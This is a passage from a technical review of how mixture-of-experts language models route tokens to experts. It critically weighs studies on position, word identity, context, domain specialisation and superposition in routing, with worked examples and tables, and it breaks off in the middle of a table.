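$$\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(x - x') \rVert + \lVert W(I - \Pi)(x - x') \rVert$$

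If the last term is negligible, two tokens that are close together in the main directions must get similar scores.

To check this, they ran 16 sequences of web text through five models. For every pair of tokens at the middle layer, they plotted the distance between the hidden states against the distance between the scores. The points form a triangle. Where the hidden states are close, the scores are close too, but where the hidden states are far apart, the scores may be close or far apart. (A few outliers come from the first token of a sequence, whose hidden state is often extreme.)

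The wide end of the triangle matters when interpreting an expert because two tokens that share an expert need not have much else in common. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similarity of expert usage, but the proposition and the plots support only "sufficient". For example, if expert A's row is (1, 0) and expert B's is (0.5, 0), the hidden states (2, 5) and (2, −5) both score 2 for A and 1 for B, although they are 10 apart. Real routers allow many more such differences. With 64 experts and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, a hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without changing any of the scores.

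Information that is enough to approximate the router's scores may not be enough to predict which experts it selects, because a tiny change in scores can swap two experts near the cut-off. Wang and colleagues kept only 1,200 of the 2,048 main directions in the hidden states of a model's tenth layer and repeated the selection on 50,000 tokens of mathematical text. The top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed on more than 40% of tokens. A routing chart that counts all selected experts equally gives these unstable choices the same weight as stable ones.

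### Position

In OLMoE, as in most current models, position enters through attention, the part of each layer that mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates the vectors that attention compares by angles that depend on position, so the attention weight between two tokens depends partly on the distance between them. A token near the start of a text also has fewer earlier tokens to attend to. The attention output is added to the residual stream just before the router and may contain some information about position.

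Bershatsky and Oseledets (2025), in *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers*, argue that routers use these traces. They first measured how often each expert runs at each position, averaged over many documents. In two Switch models, which run one expert per token, some experts ran much more often than others over long stretches of positions. In OLMoE, the rates only fluctuated around an average. They suspect the difference comes from running a single expert, but say it may instead come from a bug in the software library they used.

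Next they grouped tokens into blocks and counted an expert as active in a block if it processed any token there. They then measured an "expert correlation length", the average length of an expert's unbroken runs of active blocks. Suppose an expert processes tokens 1, 2, 4 and 7 of eight. With blocks of two tokens, it is active in the first, second and fourth blocks. Its runs are two blocks and one block long, so the average is 1.5 blocks.

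Larger blocks produce longer runs even when experts are selected at random, so the models' correlation lengths need to be compared with a random baseline. They were above that baseline and peaked in the middle layers. They also grew more slowly with block size, at an exponential rate of 0.074 in OLMoE against 0.131 for an expert that runs at random on one token in eight. Bunched activations would produce this slower growth, because they leave long gaps that only much larger blocks can span. The comparison for Switch is less reliable. Simple probability suggests that an expert running at random on one token in sixteen should have about half the growth rate of one running on one in eight, but Bershatsky and Oseledets report nearly the same rate for both.

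Long runs of the same expert are weak evidence that position affects routing. If premise 1 were true, the router would choose the legal expert repeatedly throughout a page about law, wherever that page appeared in the document. A better test is how often the router chooses each expert at each position, because averaging over many documents cancels out their topics. OLMoE showed no clear effect of position on that test.

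The strongest result is about what the hidden state contains. Bershatsky and Oseledets trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position in a 256-token sequence from the vector that enters the router of OLMoE's first MoE layer.

| What the classifier had to predict | Classes | Accuracy by chance | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which half of the sequence | 2 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Which quarter | 4 | 25% | 75.9% |
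| Which block of 16 tokens | 16 | 6.3% | 41.8% |
| Which pair of tokens | 128 | 0.8% | 6.8% |
| Exact position | 256 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Odd or even position | 2 | 50% | 49.9% |

The hidden state therefore encodes position only roughly. The 3.6% accuracy for the exact position is about nine times the chance rate, probably because guesses tend to land near the right place. The failure on odd and even positions suggests to them that the slowly rotating parts of RoPE matter here and the fast ones hardly do.

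A router is also a linear map, so a router row could in principle pick up anything this classifier found. But the classifier learned its own weights for the task, which differ from the router's. If every hidden state had an extra coordinate containing the token's position, a classifier could use it to tell the two halves of a sequence apart perfectly, while a router with zero weights on that coordinate would give the same scores as before. The experiment therefore shows that position is available to the router in OLMoE's first layer, but not whether the router uses it. Training the classifier on the router's scores instead of its inputs, or running the same passage at different positions, would have come closer to testing whether it does.

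Some signs suggest that position affects which experts the router selects. In *OpenMoE*, which introduced an early series of open mixture-of-experts models, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) plotted the share of tokens each expert received at different positions. They found some specialisation, with neighbouring positions favouring similar experts.

In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that tokens early in a text are more likely to activate "driver experts". They identify these experts by slightly changing the router scores and measuring how far the model's output distribution shifts. They split each input into five equal parts and measured the proportion of tokens in each part that activated at least one driver expert. In DeepSeek-MoE, this proportion was highest in the first part and lowest in the middle. It rose again towards the end, which the abstract does not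 mention.

This pattern may have causes other than position. On a test of general knowledge, Hu and colleagues associate driver experts with words such as "what" and "how", which often start a question. If those words activate the same experts wherever they appear, the first part of the input will still have the highest count. The unusual hidden state of the first token could also raise that count. Hu and colleagues did not move the same words to different positions, which would be necessary to tell these explanations apart.

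### Word identity

OpenMoE's routing seemed to depend almost entirely on token identity. Xue and colleagues examined a model with 32 experts per MoE layer, two of which run for each token. Text from different sources, such as books, code and scientific papers, was spread over the experts in nearly the same way. But a given token went to only a few experts, whatever sentence it appeared in, which they called "context-independent specialization". The fragment "ed", for example, went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led".

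The tokens that each expert received most often show the pattern clearly. One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". Expert 21 received a large share of mathematics and code, and its most frequent tokens included the equals sign, the word "and" and the line break. Xue and colleagues conclude that it appeared to specialise in mathematics and code because such texts contain many of these tokens. Someone who saw only a chart of domains might have called it the mathematics expert, although premise 1 does not hold for it.

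They also compared training checkpoints and found that the router's choice of experts for the tokens "ed" and "an" stayed almost the same, even after a large change in the training data. They suggest that developers could remove the trainable router after the warm-up stage.

Later work disputes how far OpenMoE's (2024) finding applies. Wang and colleagues found that context clearly affects routing in gpt-oss-20b. They attribute OpenMoE's result to insufficient training but did not test this explanation, which would also have to cover DeepSeek-MoE, a model from another team. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern in that model but not in Mixtral. They suspect Mixtral differs because its developers built it from a dense model that had already learned to use context.

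The choice of tokens may have made routing look less dependent on context than it was. The fragment "ed" usually marks a past tense or a participle, so its contexts differ much more in subject than in grammar. A router that responded to a token's grammatical role would therefore send most occurrences of "ed" to the same experts, as would a router that responded only to the token's identity.

In *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024) tested directly whether routing reflects a token's part of speech (noun, verb and so on). They ran 5,000 English sentences through six models and recorded each token's path, the list of experts selected for it at every layer. Mixtral selects two experts per token in each of its 32 layers, so a path contains 64 selections. They then trained a small neural network to predict a token's part of speech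 from its path alone.

The predictions were right for 75% to 89% of tokens, depending on the model, with OLMoE the lowest and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE the highest. In Phi's most specialised layer for punctuation, two of the 16 experts received 84.5% of all punctuation tokens, compared with 12.5% under an even spread. The corresponding figure for nouns was 61.2%.

However, looking up each word's most common part of speech gives 91% accuracy. Antoine and colleagues note that this comparison favours the lookup because the network never sees the word, but the path may reveal it. If "the" nearly always takes the same path, the network can learn to label that path a determiner even if the router doesn't respond to grammar. The same word could also appear in both the training and the test data, which would make this easier. Punctuation has the same problem, since a handful of tokens make up most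 of it. A stronger test would use only words like "drink", which can be a noun or a verb, and check whether the path changes with the part of speech.

### Context

To separate context from word identity, an experiment has to keep one fixed and vary the other. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) varied each in turn in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. They first used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences of some pairs and different meanings in others, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". In the second experiment, they changed one word and kept the rest of the sentence. For example, in "My last show was glorious!" they replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which keeps the meaning, or with "notable", which does not.

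They counted how many selected experts two occurrences had in common and corrected for chance. Two random selections of $k$ experts out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ on average, so for an observed overlap of $o$ they computed

$$\text{score} = \frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

A score of 1 means the selections are identical, and 0 means they overlap no more than chance predicts. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, selects 8 of 256 experts in each layer, so two random selections would share 0.25 experts on average. If two occurrences share six experts, the score is 5.75/7.75, or about 0.74.

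In both experiments, occurrences with the same meaning shared more experts than occurrences with different meanings in all six models tested (p < 0.001 in every case). The gap was largest in the middle layers and tended to be wider in larger models. But the average differences were small, about 0.06 or less. In DeepSeek-R1, a difference of 0.06 would be about half an expert out of eight.

The experiment with the shared word is better evidence that context affects routing, because the word stays the same (apart from endings such as the "s" in "carries"). In the other experiment, "glorious" and "splendid" might share experts because the model represents them with similar vectors before it takes context into account.

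The set-up also affects what the shared-word result means. Olson and colleagues put each sentence into a request to define the word, wrote the start of the model's answer, and measured routing where the word appeared in that answer rather than in the original sentence. At that point the model is about to write a definition, and different senses of a word need different definitions. The routing could therefore reflect the text the model is preparing to write as much as the meaning of the word it has read. Two sentences that use a word in the same sense may also be more alike in topic.

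Wang and colleagues ran a simpler comparison on gpt-oss-20b. They placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about coding, and recorded which experts ran on it. The two occurrences shared most of their experts in the first layer, but fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts showed the same trend. One word and one sentence are too few to establish how general the effect is, but it would be expected from the architecture, because each layer of attention mixes more of the surrounding text into a token's representation.

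Shuffling or reversing the tokens of 16 texts lowered the highest router probability at each token, on average. These changes keep the same tokens but destroy most of the context. A router that responded only to token identity would have given each token the same probabilities in any order. Part of a high router probability may therefore reflect how closely the text resembles ordinary text, regardless of its subject.

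These results fit a router that depends heavily on the word, especially in early layers, with a smaller effect of context that grows with depth. Neither "context-independent" nor "semantic" describes this well. Any claim that the legal expert specializes in law should therefore come after a list of the tokens most often routed to it. If the list consists of "shall", "pursuant" and the section sign, it may be enough to say that the expert processes those tokens.

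### Tracing a score to earlier parts of the model

It is possible to calculate how much of a router score comes directly from the word. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At layer $\ell$, the vector behind the router's input is the token's embedding $e$ (the fixed vector for that word or fragment), plus the outputs $a_c$ of the attention layers so far, plus the outputs $m_c$ of the earlier MoE layers. The model divides this sum by a measure of its size, $\rho$, and rescales each coordinate by a fixed amount. With that rescaling folded into the router's rows $\tilde{w}_i$, the score becomes

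$$s_i = \frac{1}{\rho} \left( \tilde{w}_i \cdot e + \sum_{c \le \ell} \tilde{w}_i \cdot a_c + \sum_{c < \ell} \tilde{w}_i \cdot m_c \right)$$

Each term is the part of the score that one component contributes. Only differences between scores affect routing, so Li and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much its contribution varies from expert to expert.

| Source of the score | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Variance |
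|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2.67 |
| Attention | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Earlier MoE layers | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Total | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | |

In this invented example, the word alone would favour A, but the output of the earlier experts moves B to the top. Attention raises every score equally, so it makes no difference.

Li and colleagues applied this to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, using web text samples cut to 32 tokens. In OLMoE, the embedding strongly influenced routing in the first two MoE layers, but its influence faded quickly with depth. Attention outputs mattered most near the bottom of the model. From about the fifth MoE layer on, the outputs of earlier MoE layers usually influenced routing more than attention outputs did.

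A few experts had an outsized influence on routing. One of them, expert 9 in OLMoE's second MoE layer, affected routing many layers later. When Li and colleagues removed its contributions to the router scores in later layers, the ranking of the selected experts there changed much more than when they did the same for any other expert in its layer. A high router probability in a late layer can therefore depend on whether a particular early expert ran, and a list of the words most associated with the late expert would not show this.

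Later routers can still depend indirectly on word identity even as the embedding's contribution fades. In early layers, the word largely determines which experts run, and those experts compute their outputs partly from the word. The formula assigns these outputs to the earlier MoE layers because it identifies which component wrote a vector into the residual stream, but not what information the vector carries. Samples of 32 tokens also leave little room for context to build up.

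The same method helps interpret the findings on grammar and position. Li and colleagues plotted the part of the scores that comes from the embedding and found that tokens cluster by part of speech, with function words such as determiners in tight groups. But a token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so apart from the scaling factor $\rho$, this part of the score cannot vary with the token's grammatical role. The clusters show that words of the same class have similar embeddings. The plot showed little effect of position, except for the first token. This is not evidence against such an effect, because position would affect the scores mainly through attention, which the plot leaves out.

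### Prompts and generated text

Most of these studies measure routing on existing text. Antoine and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study tokens that a model generates. Wang and colleagues did, and found that a model's routing on a prompt can poorly predict its routing on the answer.

In one experiment, Ling-mini, a model trained to follow instructions, received pairs of related requests. Some pairs asked for different concepts in the same style, some for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and some for solutions to competition problems in different languages. While the model processed the prompts, it used the experts in nearly the same proportions for both members of each pair. Once it began to answer, the proportions stayed close for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompts did not predict which. An expert that appears not to respond to a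 distinction in the prompt may therefore respond to it in the answer.

The results for gpt-oss-20b are more extreme. Wang and colleagues compared a difficult 411-token exam question with a 2,500-token encyclopedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. In the late layers, the model used nearly identical sets of experts for the two prompts. As the model generated its answer to the exam question, its routing became less similar to the routing for the Wimbledon passage.

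They confirmed this by deleting experts. In the last layers, they kept only the 12 of 32 experts that ran most often on a single paragraph they had written. When they did this in the last two layers, the model's prediction error on prompts about four topics rose by less than 10%. On text that included answers, the error rose substantially, whether gpt-oss-20b or another source had written the answers. So the deleted experts did matter, but a study that used only prompts would have found that they did almost nothing.

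Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is that gpt-oss-20b begins every answer with the same fixed markers, followed by a stock phrase such as "We need to". If hidden states in the last layers mainly represent the coming output, different prompts would produce similar hidden states and therefore similar routing. Consistent with this, the effect is weaker without the chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message, and they did not find a comparable effect in a version of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B that follows instructions but does not write out its reasoning first.

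This explanation is incomplete, however, because only the last token of a prompt directly predicts the start of the answer, while the similarity covers the experts used across the whole prompt. The direction that all the hidden states share may also contribute. In models that route different prompts differently, repeating each prompt up to 12 times strengthened that direction and made the routing of unrelated texts more similar.

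The fact that a late-layer expert in gpt-oss-20b runs on most tokens of a legal prompt doesn't show that it specializes in legal text, because it would probably run about as often on a prompt about the history of Wimbledon.

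## Whether the tokens sent to one expert share a subject

An expert whose routing follows content may still have no single subject, because it might respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In that case premise 2 fails even though premise 1 holds. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b seems to be an example. Lasy and colleagues picked it at random and had a language model describe the tokens it receives. The description covers injuries ("bruised", "blister"), electronic components such as diodes and resistors, the last fragments of brand names, and a mix of code, mathematics and legal citations. Someone who looked only at its routing on case law might call it a legal expert.

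### Domain charts

The idea that experts have subjects comes largely from charts like those in the technical reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3. OLMoE's routing is strongly uneven on distinctive domains such as scientific papers, but on general web text each expert's share of tokens is much closer to even. Even these charts don't show that each expert has one subject, because in a middle layer of OLMoE, code and scientific papers often activated the same experts.

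The best-known contrary result, from 2024, concerns Mixtral. Its developers measured what fraction of each expert's tokens came from each source in the Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source. As Lasy and colleagues recount, the fractions varied little, and Mixtral's developers concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic. Mixtral's routing still seems to depend somewhat on the kind of text. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) plotted which pairs of experts Mixtral selects on web text and on mathematics problems, and found that it selected some pairs more often than others, particularly on the mathematics.

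Mixtral may also be unusual because its experts probably all started as copies of one dense network, which could limit how far they diverge. Lasy and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, with about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile sources. For expert $i$ and source $u$, they computed

$$\frac{P(u \mid i)}{P(u)} = \frac{P(i \mid u)}{P(i)}$$

The left side is the source's share of the expert's tokens divided by the source's share of the whole collection. By Bayes' rule, this equals the right side, which is OLMoE's domain specialisation divided by the expert's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means that the expert receives the same proportion of the source's tokens as of all tokens. The model runs 4 of 32 experts, so an expert with an average load can reach at most 8, which happens when it receives every token from the source.

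A few experts had strong spikes on sources such as GitHub or arXiv, but most values were close to 1 in the early, middle and late layers that Lasy and colleagues examined. This rules out a model in which each source has its own experts. It is weaker evidence about subjects, because a text's source only roughly indicates its subject. Legal language, for example, could appear in several of the 16 sources, and Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the real domains might cut across the sources.

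Other researchers have found experts that run preferentially on particular languages, which seems to favour the domain view. Lasy and colleagues reply that this shows only that the expert takes part in processing the language. Spanish could still be a small fraction of the tokens sent to an expert that runs preferentially on Spanish. Similarly, the OLMoE expert that receives nearly all tokens from scientific papers probably gets most of its tokens from other sources.

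### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the same few experts dominate in every domain. They examined OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose 57 subjects they sorted into nine domains. For each layer and domain, they ranked the experts by average routing weight. An expert became a candidate if it ranked among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains, where $k$ is the number of experts the model runs per token. They kept the candidates with the best combinations of high average rank and stable rank, and call this group a "standing committee".

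The committees have between one and five members. They have more than half of the routing mass in 15 of the 90 layers that Wang, Xu and colleagues list, and their share in OLMoE never exceeds 44%. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the committees consistently capture the majority of routing mass across layers.

The shares also depend heavily on how many experts the router selects for each token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses six routed experts per token. If it always used the same six and weighted them equally, each would have a share of one sixth, which is not far from the reported shares.

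| Committee members | Layers | Share if six experts split the mass equally | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16.7% | 20–24% |
| 2 | 10 | 33.3% | 32–46% |
| 3 | 8 | 50.0% | 44–61% |
| 4 | 3 | 66.7% | 66–71% |

So a committee with 70% of the mass is mostly a committee with four members. The more substantial finding is that the selected set itself hardly changes between domains. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the top experts of each pair of domains by dividing the number of experts they share by the number that appear in either set. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. (Two sets of eight that differ in one expert would score 7/9, or 0.78.)

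The overlap between subjects was measured from the routing at the last token of each question, except where noted. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same few tokens whatever the subject, and a token tends to go to the same experts wherever it appears. The overlap may therefore show that a model uses the same experts when it is about to answer a question in law or in chemistry. It doesn't show which experts processed the earlier tokens about contracts or acids.

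They repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but with mostly different members. In the layers they report, only 8 of the 28 committee places belong to experts that were also on the same layer's committee for MMLU. That is more overlap than chance would give, but committees that change this much with the kind of input are hardly independent of domain.

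Wang and colleagues suggest that committees reflect something the hidden states share, such as the sentence structure of the test questions. A case study in *The Illusion of Specialization* fits this suggestion. Words such as "which", "what" and "the", along with question marks, went to the same committee members in several domains, while specialist terms were spread over many experts. If one description fits all these committee members, it is grammatical, and a high router probability on legal questions would not be evidence that they specialize in law.

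### Two hypotheses about specialisation

Lasy and colleagues argue that some fine-grained categories of text must share an expert, because text contains far more of these categories than a layer has experts. They call the categories "micro-domains", and give anatomy, diseases and medical procedures as examples within medicine. The disagreement is over which micro-domains share an expert.

Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, similar micro-domains go to the same expert. One expert might receive anatomy, diseases and procedures, and "medicine" would describe it well. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert receives unrelated micro-domains, such as diseases, diodes and brand names. The router can send tokens to this expert just as regularly, but no single subject covers them.

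They give two reasons to expect one expert's tokens to cover unrelated subjects. One comes from earlier work on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting several features share the same neurons. Features that share neurons interfere with each other when they are active at the same time, so sharing works best for features that rarely occur together. An expert that handled both diseases and medical procedures would often have to process both at once. Diseases and diodes rarely appear together, so an expert can use the same neurons for both with little interference.

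There is also an argument for grouping similar inputs, which is that they may need similar processing. One expert could then handle all of medicine with weights that it would otherwise have to divide among unrelated tasks. The interference argument doesn't establish whether the harm from interference outweighs the benefit of reusing weights, so support for the hypothesis has to come from measurements.

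Their other reason is that load balancing over narrow batches spreads each batch's subject over all the experts, as the section on training showed, so after many batches every expert has received some of each subject. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's training batches contained about 4 million tokens, which is far too many for one subject to fill. The argument would apply to OLMoE only if its balancing loss used much smaller groups within those batches. OpenAI hasn't published the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

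### The cluster test

To compare the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for micro-domains. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as names of electronic components. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b has 131,072 features and the one for OLMoE has 32,768.

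They then looked for the features that do most to get an expert selected. An expert runs if its router score beats the threshold set by its competitors. Writing $\tau_i$ for the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, the margin is

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

In the toy layer from the first section, three of four experts run, and the scores of A to D are ln 3, 0, 0 and −1. For C, the third-highest score among the other three experts is −1, so C has a margin of 1. For D, it is 0, so D has a margin of −1 and doesn't run.

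If feature $f$ has strength $z_f$ and direction $d_f$, it adds approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f \, d_f \cdot \nabla m_i$$

to expert $i$'s margin, where $\nabla m_i$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden state. A feature is a good candidate if it makes a large positive addition on tokens where the expert runs and a small one elsewhere. They scored features by the difference between those two averages, gave each feature to at most one expert, and kept the 20 highest-scoring features for each expert.

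A language model wrote a short description of each feature, based on the text that activates it most strongly. Lasy and colleagues sorted these descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features occupied. They argue that the count should be 1 if an expert has a single subject. It should approach 20 if the expert's features have nothing in common.

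The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. They compare these figures with what random assignment would give. A random feature misses a particular cluster with probability 49/50, so 20 random features would occupy on average

$$50 \left( 1 - \left( \tfrac{49}{50} \right)^{20} \right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The experts' features are therefore somewhat more alike than a random collection but far from a single subject, and Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for superposed specialisation.

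The random baseline assumes that all clusters are the same size. If five of the 50 clusters held 60% of the features, 20 random features would occupy only about 12 clusters, and the experts' features would look almost random. Shuffling the features among the experts and counting the clusters again would give a baseline that uses the real cluster sizes.

A value of 1 is too strict a prediction for the domain view, because a broad subject such as medicine could easily take up three or four of 50 clusters. A layer of gpt-oss-20b also has only 32 experts, so some would need to cover more than one cluster for every cluster to have an expert. Still, 11 is much higher than three or four.

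### Whether exclusive features inflate the count

Assigning each feature to only one expert could make experts look more diverse than they are. Suppose experts A and B both specialise in law, and the same 20 legal features matter most to each. Without the restriction, both would get all 20 features and score 1. If they had to split the features, each might get 10 and fill its other 10 places with features from further down its list. If those came from 10 other clusters, each expert would score 11, about the number that Lasy and colleagues found.

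This is plausible because gpt-oss-20b runs four experts on every token and OLMoE runs eight. Features that help select one expert will often help select others too.

The dictionaries are large, though. Twenty features for each of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts make 640, about 0.5% of those available, and the proportion in OLMoE is about 4%. Lasy and colleagues also found that many features carry overlapping information about routing, so an expert that lost one legal feature to a competitor might well have another nearly as good. The restriction probably raises the count, but measuring by how much would require rerunning the test without it. OLMoE has more experts competing for a smaller dictionary, so its count should be inflated more, yet it is slightly lower.

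Lasy and colleagues report the count only for the deepest layer they tested in each model, and a domain expert would be more likely to appear in the layers this leaves out. In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, unrelated prompts activate nearly the same experts, and OLMoE's expert on scientific papers is in the first layer.

An expert can respond to tokens from many unrelated topics and still follow one short rule. One of the contribution-based labels from Herbst and colleagues failed on an expert near the start of OLMoE whose passages concerned network services, a bed upholstered in faux leather and the Wehrmacht. The expert was responding to tokens that follow fragments such as "up" and "We". A test based on the subject of the text would miss such a rule, and the cluster test would catch it only if the descriptions of the individual features mentioned the fragments.

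Lasy and colleagues raise the related possibility that tokens share an expert because they need similar processing rather than because they have similar meanings. They leave this to future work. If so, premise 2 would be true of some experts, but their descriptions wouldn't be subjects like "legal" or "medical".

### How well features explain routing

If an expert has many unrelated triggers, a good explanation should list them. Lasy and colleagues first checked whether sparse autoencoder features are enough to predict routing. For each expert, they trained a simple classifier on these features to predict whether the expert would run on a token. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that are correct with the share of real activations that the classifier finds, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

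| Information used for prediction | gpt-oss-20b, layer 12 | OLMoE, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Current and previous token | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Largest raw coordinates of the hidden state | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Largest principal components | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Features predict routing best in both models, but their advantage over the current token is much greater in gpt-oss-20b. The figure of 0.73 is also from only one layer. In the other four layers of gpt-oss-20b tested with the same autoencoder setting, the figure ranged from 0.44 to 0.79, and the raw coordinates did better than the features in the layer that scored 0.44.

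When the classifier could use only the strongest feature at each token, its score in layer 12 fell from 0.73 to 0.19. Lasy and colleagues see this as further support for superposed specialisation. The inference is weak, because one subject can also have many features. A classifier for a purely medical expert might need separate features for bones, drugs and symptoms. It would also need information about competing experts, since a token goes to the medical expert only if that expert's router score is high enough relative to theirs.

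For each expert, they then gave a language model passages containing the expert's 45 best features, some where the expert ran and some where it didn't, and had it describe when the expert is selected. Another model used the description to judge which of 100 new passages contained a token routed to the expert (15 did). They call this method RouterInterp.

The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. A lookup table of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, while labels built from the size of each expert's contribution scored 0.38 and 0.31. Answering "yes" to every passage would give 0.26. (The 65% improvement that they report for gpt-oss-20b is relative to the lookup table. The abstract that Lasy and colleagues published with the ICML conference gives 77%.)

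Part of the improvement over the table comes from using a language model at all. When the language model was given ordinary passages on which the expert ran, without any features, its descriptions scored 0.42. The features account for a further gain of about 0.07 on gpt-oss-20b, and this gain appeared in all five layers at both autoencoder settings.

A score of 0.49 is better than the alternatives but still reflects many errors. At the reported precision and recall, a description would match about 10 of the 15 passages that activate the expert and about 11 of the 85 that don't. The descriptions are also long, because each additional feature can add another unrelated trigger. Going from 25 features to 45 added roughly 90 tokens and raised the score by only about 0.03. For most experts, even a long list of subjects predicts routing imperfectly, and a one-word label would probably do much worse.

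### Different solutions to the same problem

Wang and colleagues tested how closely expert use follows content, using texts that can share a subject while differing in nearly every other way. They took 60 models' solutions to 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, ran them through three mixture-of-experts models, and recorded which experts processed them. For each solution they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80% of the tokens, and they compared two lists by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one.

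Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. Repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped much more. This pattern held in all layers and in all three models that processed the solutions.

So the way a solution is written affects routing about as much as the problem it solves. The models that wrote the solutions differ in notation, length and stock phrases, and any of these could explain the effect. It is therefore risky to conclude from one model's solutions that an expert handles a particular type of problem. The comparison doesn't rule out an expert for mathematics as a whole, because every text in it was about mathematics.

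The 60% overlap alone also doesn't show how much two solutions have in common, because random lists would overlap too. If each list contained three-quarters of the experts, two random lists would overlap by 60% on average. If the model used its experts perfectly evenly, covering 80% of the tokens would take 80% of the experts, and random lists of that length would overlap by 67%. Real use is less even, so the lists are shorter and chance overlap is lower. The comparison with repeated solutions by the same model is more informative because it uses the same measure.

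### One expert and the joint pattern

Much more can be inferred about a text from all the routing decisions together than from a single expert's routing, which reveals little. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded which four of the 32 experts gpt-oss-20b selected for each token in each of its 24 layers. They discarded the router probabilities and the order of the four experts, then trained a network on 100 million tokens to reconstruct the text from the selections.

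Using only the expert selections for one token, the network identified that token correctly 63.1% of the time, from a vocabulary of 201,088. A larger network, given the selections for 32 consecutive tokens, recovered 91.2% of the tokens on new text. Some of that accuracy comes from the regularity of English, since a network that has recovered most of a sentence can often predict the rest. The single-token network has no neighbouring tokens to use, although it can still favour common tokens when it is uncertain.

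This is compatible with experts that have no clear subject. For example, a layer might have four experts and run two of them on each token in a collection of text on six equally common subjects.

| Subject | Experts that run |
|---|---|
| Law | A and B |
| Medicine | A and C |
| Chess | A and D |
| Cooking | B and C |
| Code | B and D |
| Poetry | C and D |

Expert A runs on all legal text, so a chart of domain specialisation would show 100% for law. But A also runs on all text about medicine and chess, and when it runs, the chance that the text is legal is one in three. If A and B both run, the text is certainly legal. Every expert runs on half the tokens, so the load is even.

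Identifying one of six subjects takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits. Knowing whether expert A ran gives 1 bit, because it halves the possibilities. Knowing which pair of experts ran gives all 2.58 bits, so the routing identifies the subject every time, even though none of the four experts has a subject of its own.

The gap is larger in gpt-oss-20b. Knowing whether a particular expert ran gives at most 0.54 bits if it runs on one token in eight, while identifying one token from the vocabulary could take up to 17.6 bits. Each layer has 35,960 possible sets of four experts, so its routing can carry up to 15.1 bits, or up to 363 bits across 24 layers. Actual routing is far less varied. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate the information in each layer separately and get a total of 206 bits, which is still an upper limit because much of the information overlaps between layers.

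Much of what the network decodes may be word identity rather than subject. Nuriyev and Kulp also tested only short sequences, and did not test whether a network trained on one model's routing works on another's. But their result suggests that the set of experts that run together, or the path a token takes through the layers, might be a better unit for interpretation than the single expert. Lasy and colleagues propose studying both. A person can read a description of each of a layer's 32 experts, but there are 35,960 possible sets of four, too many to read a description of each.

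## Router probability and the expert's contribution to the output

Even an expert with a clear subject may add little to the tokens it receives. The layer's arithmetic does not guarantee premise 3, that a high router probability means a large contribution, because the router computes its probabilities before any expert runs. Whether the premise holds depends on the vectors that the experts output.

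### Length, direction and effect on the next token

An expert's contribution is its gate weight times its output vector, so the contribution's length is

$$\lVert c_i \rVert = g_i \, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

In the toy layer, the gate weights and the lengths give different rankings.

| Expert | Gate weight | Length of output | Contribution | Length of contribution | Effect on a next token in direction (1, 0) |
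|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | +0.6 |
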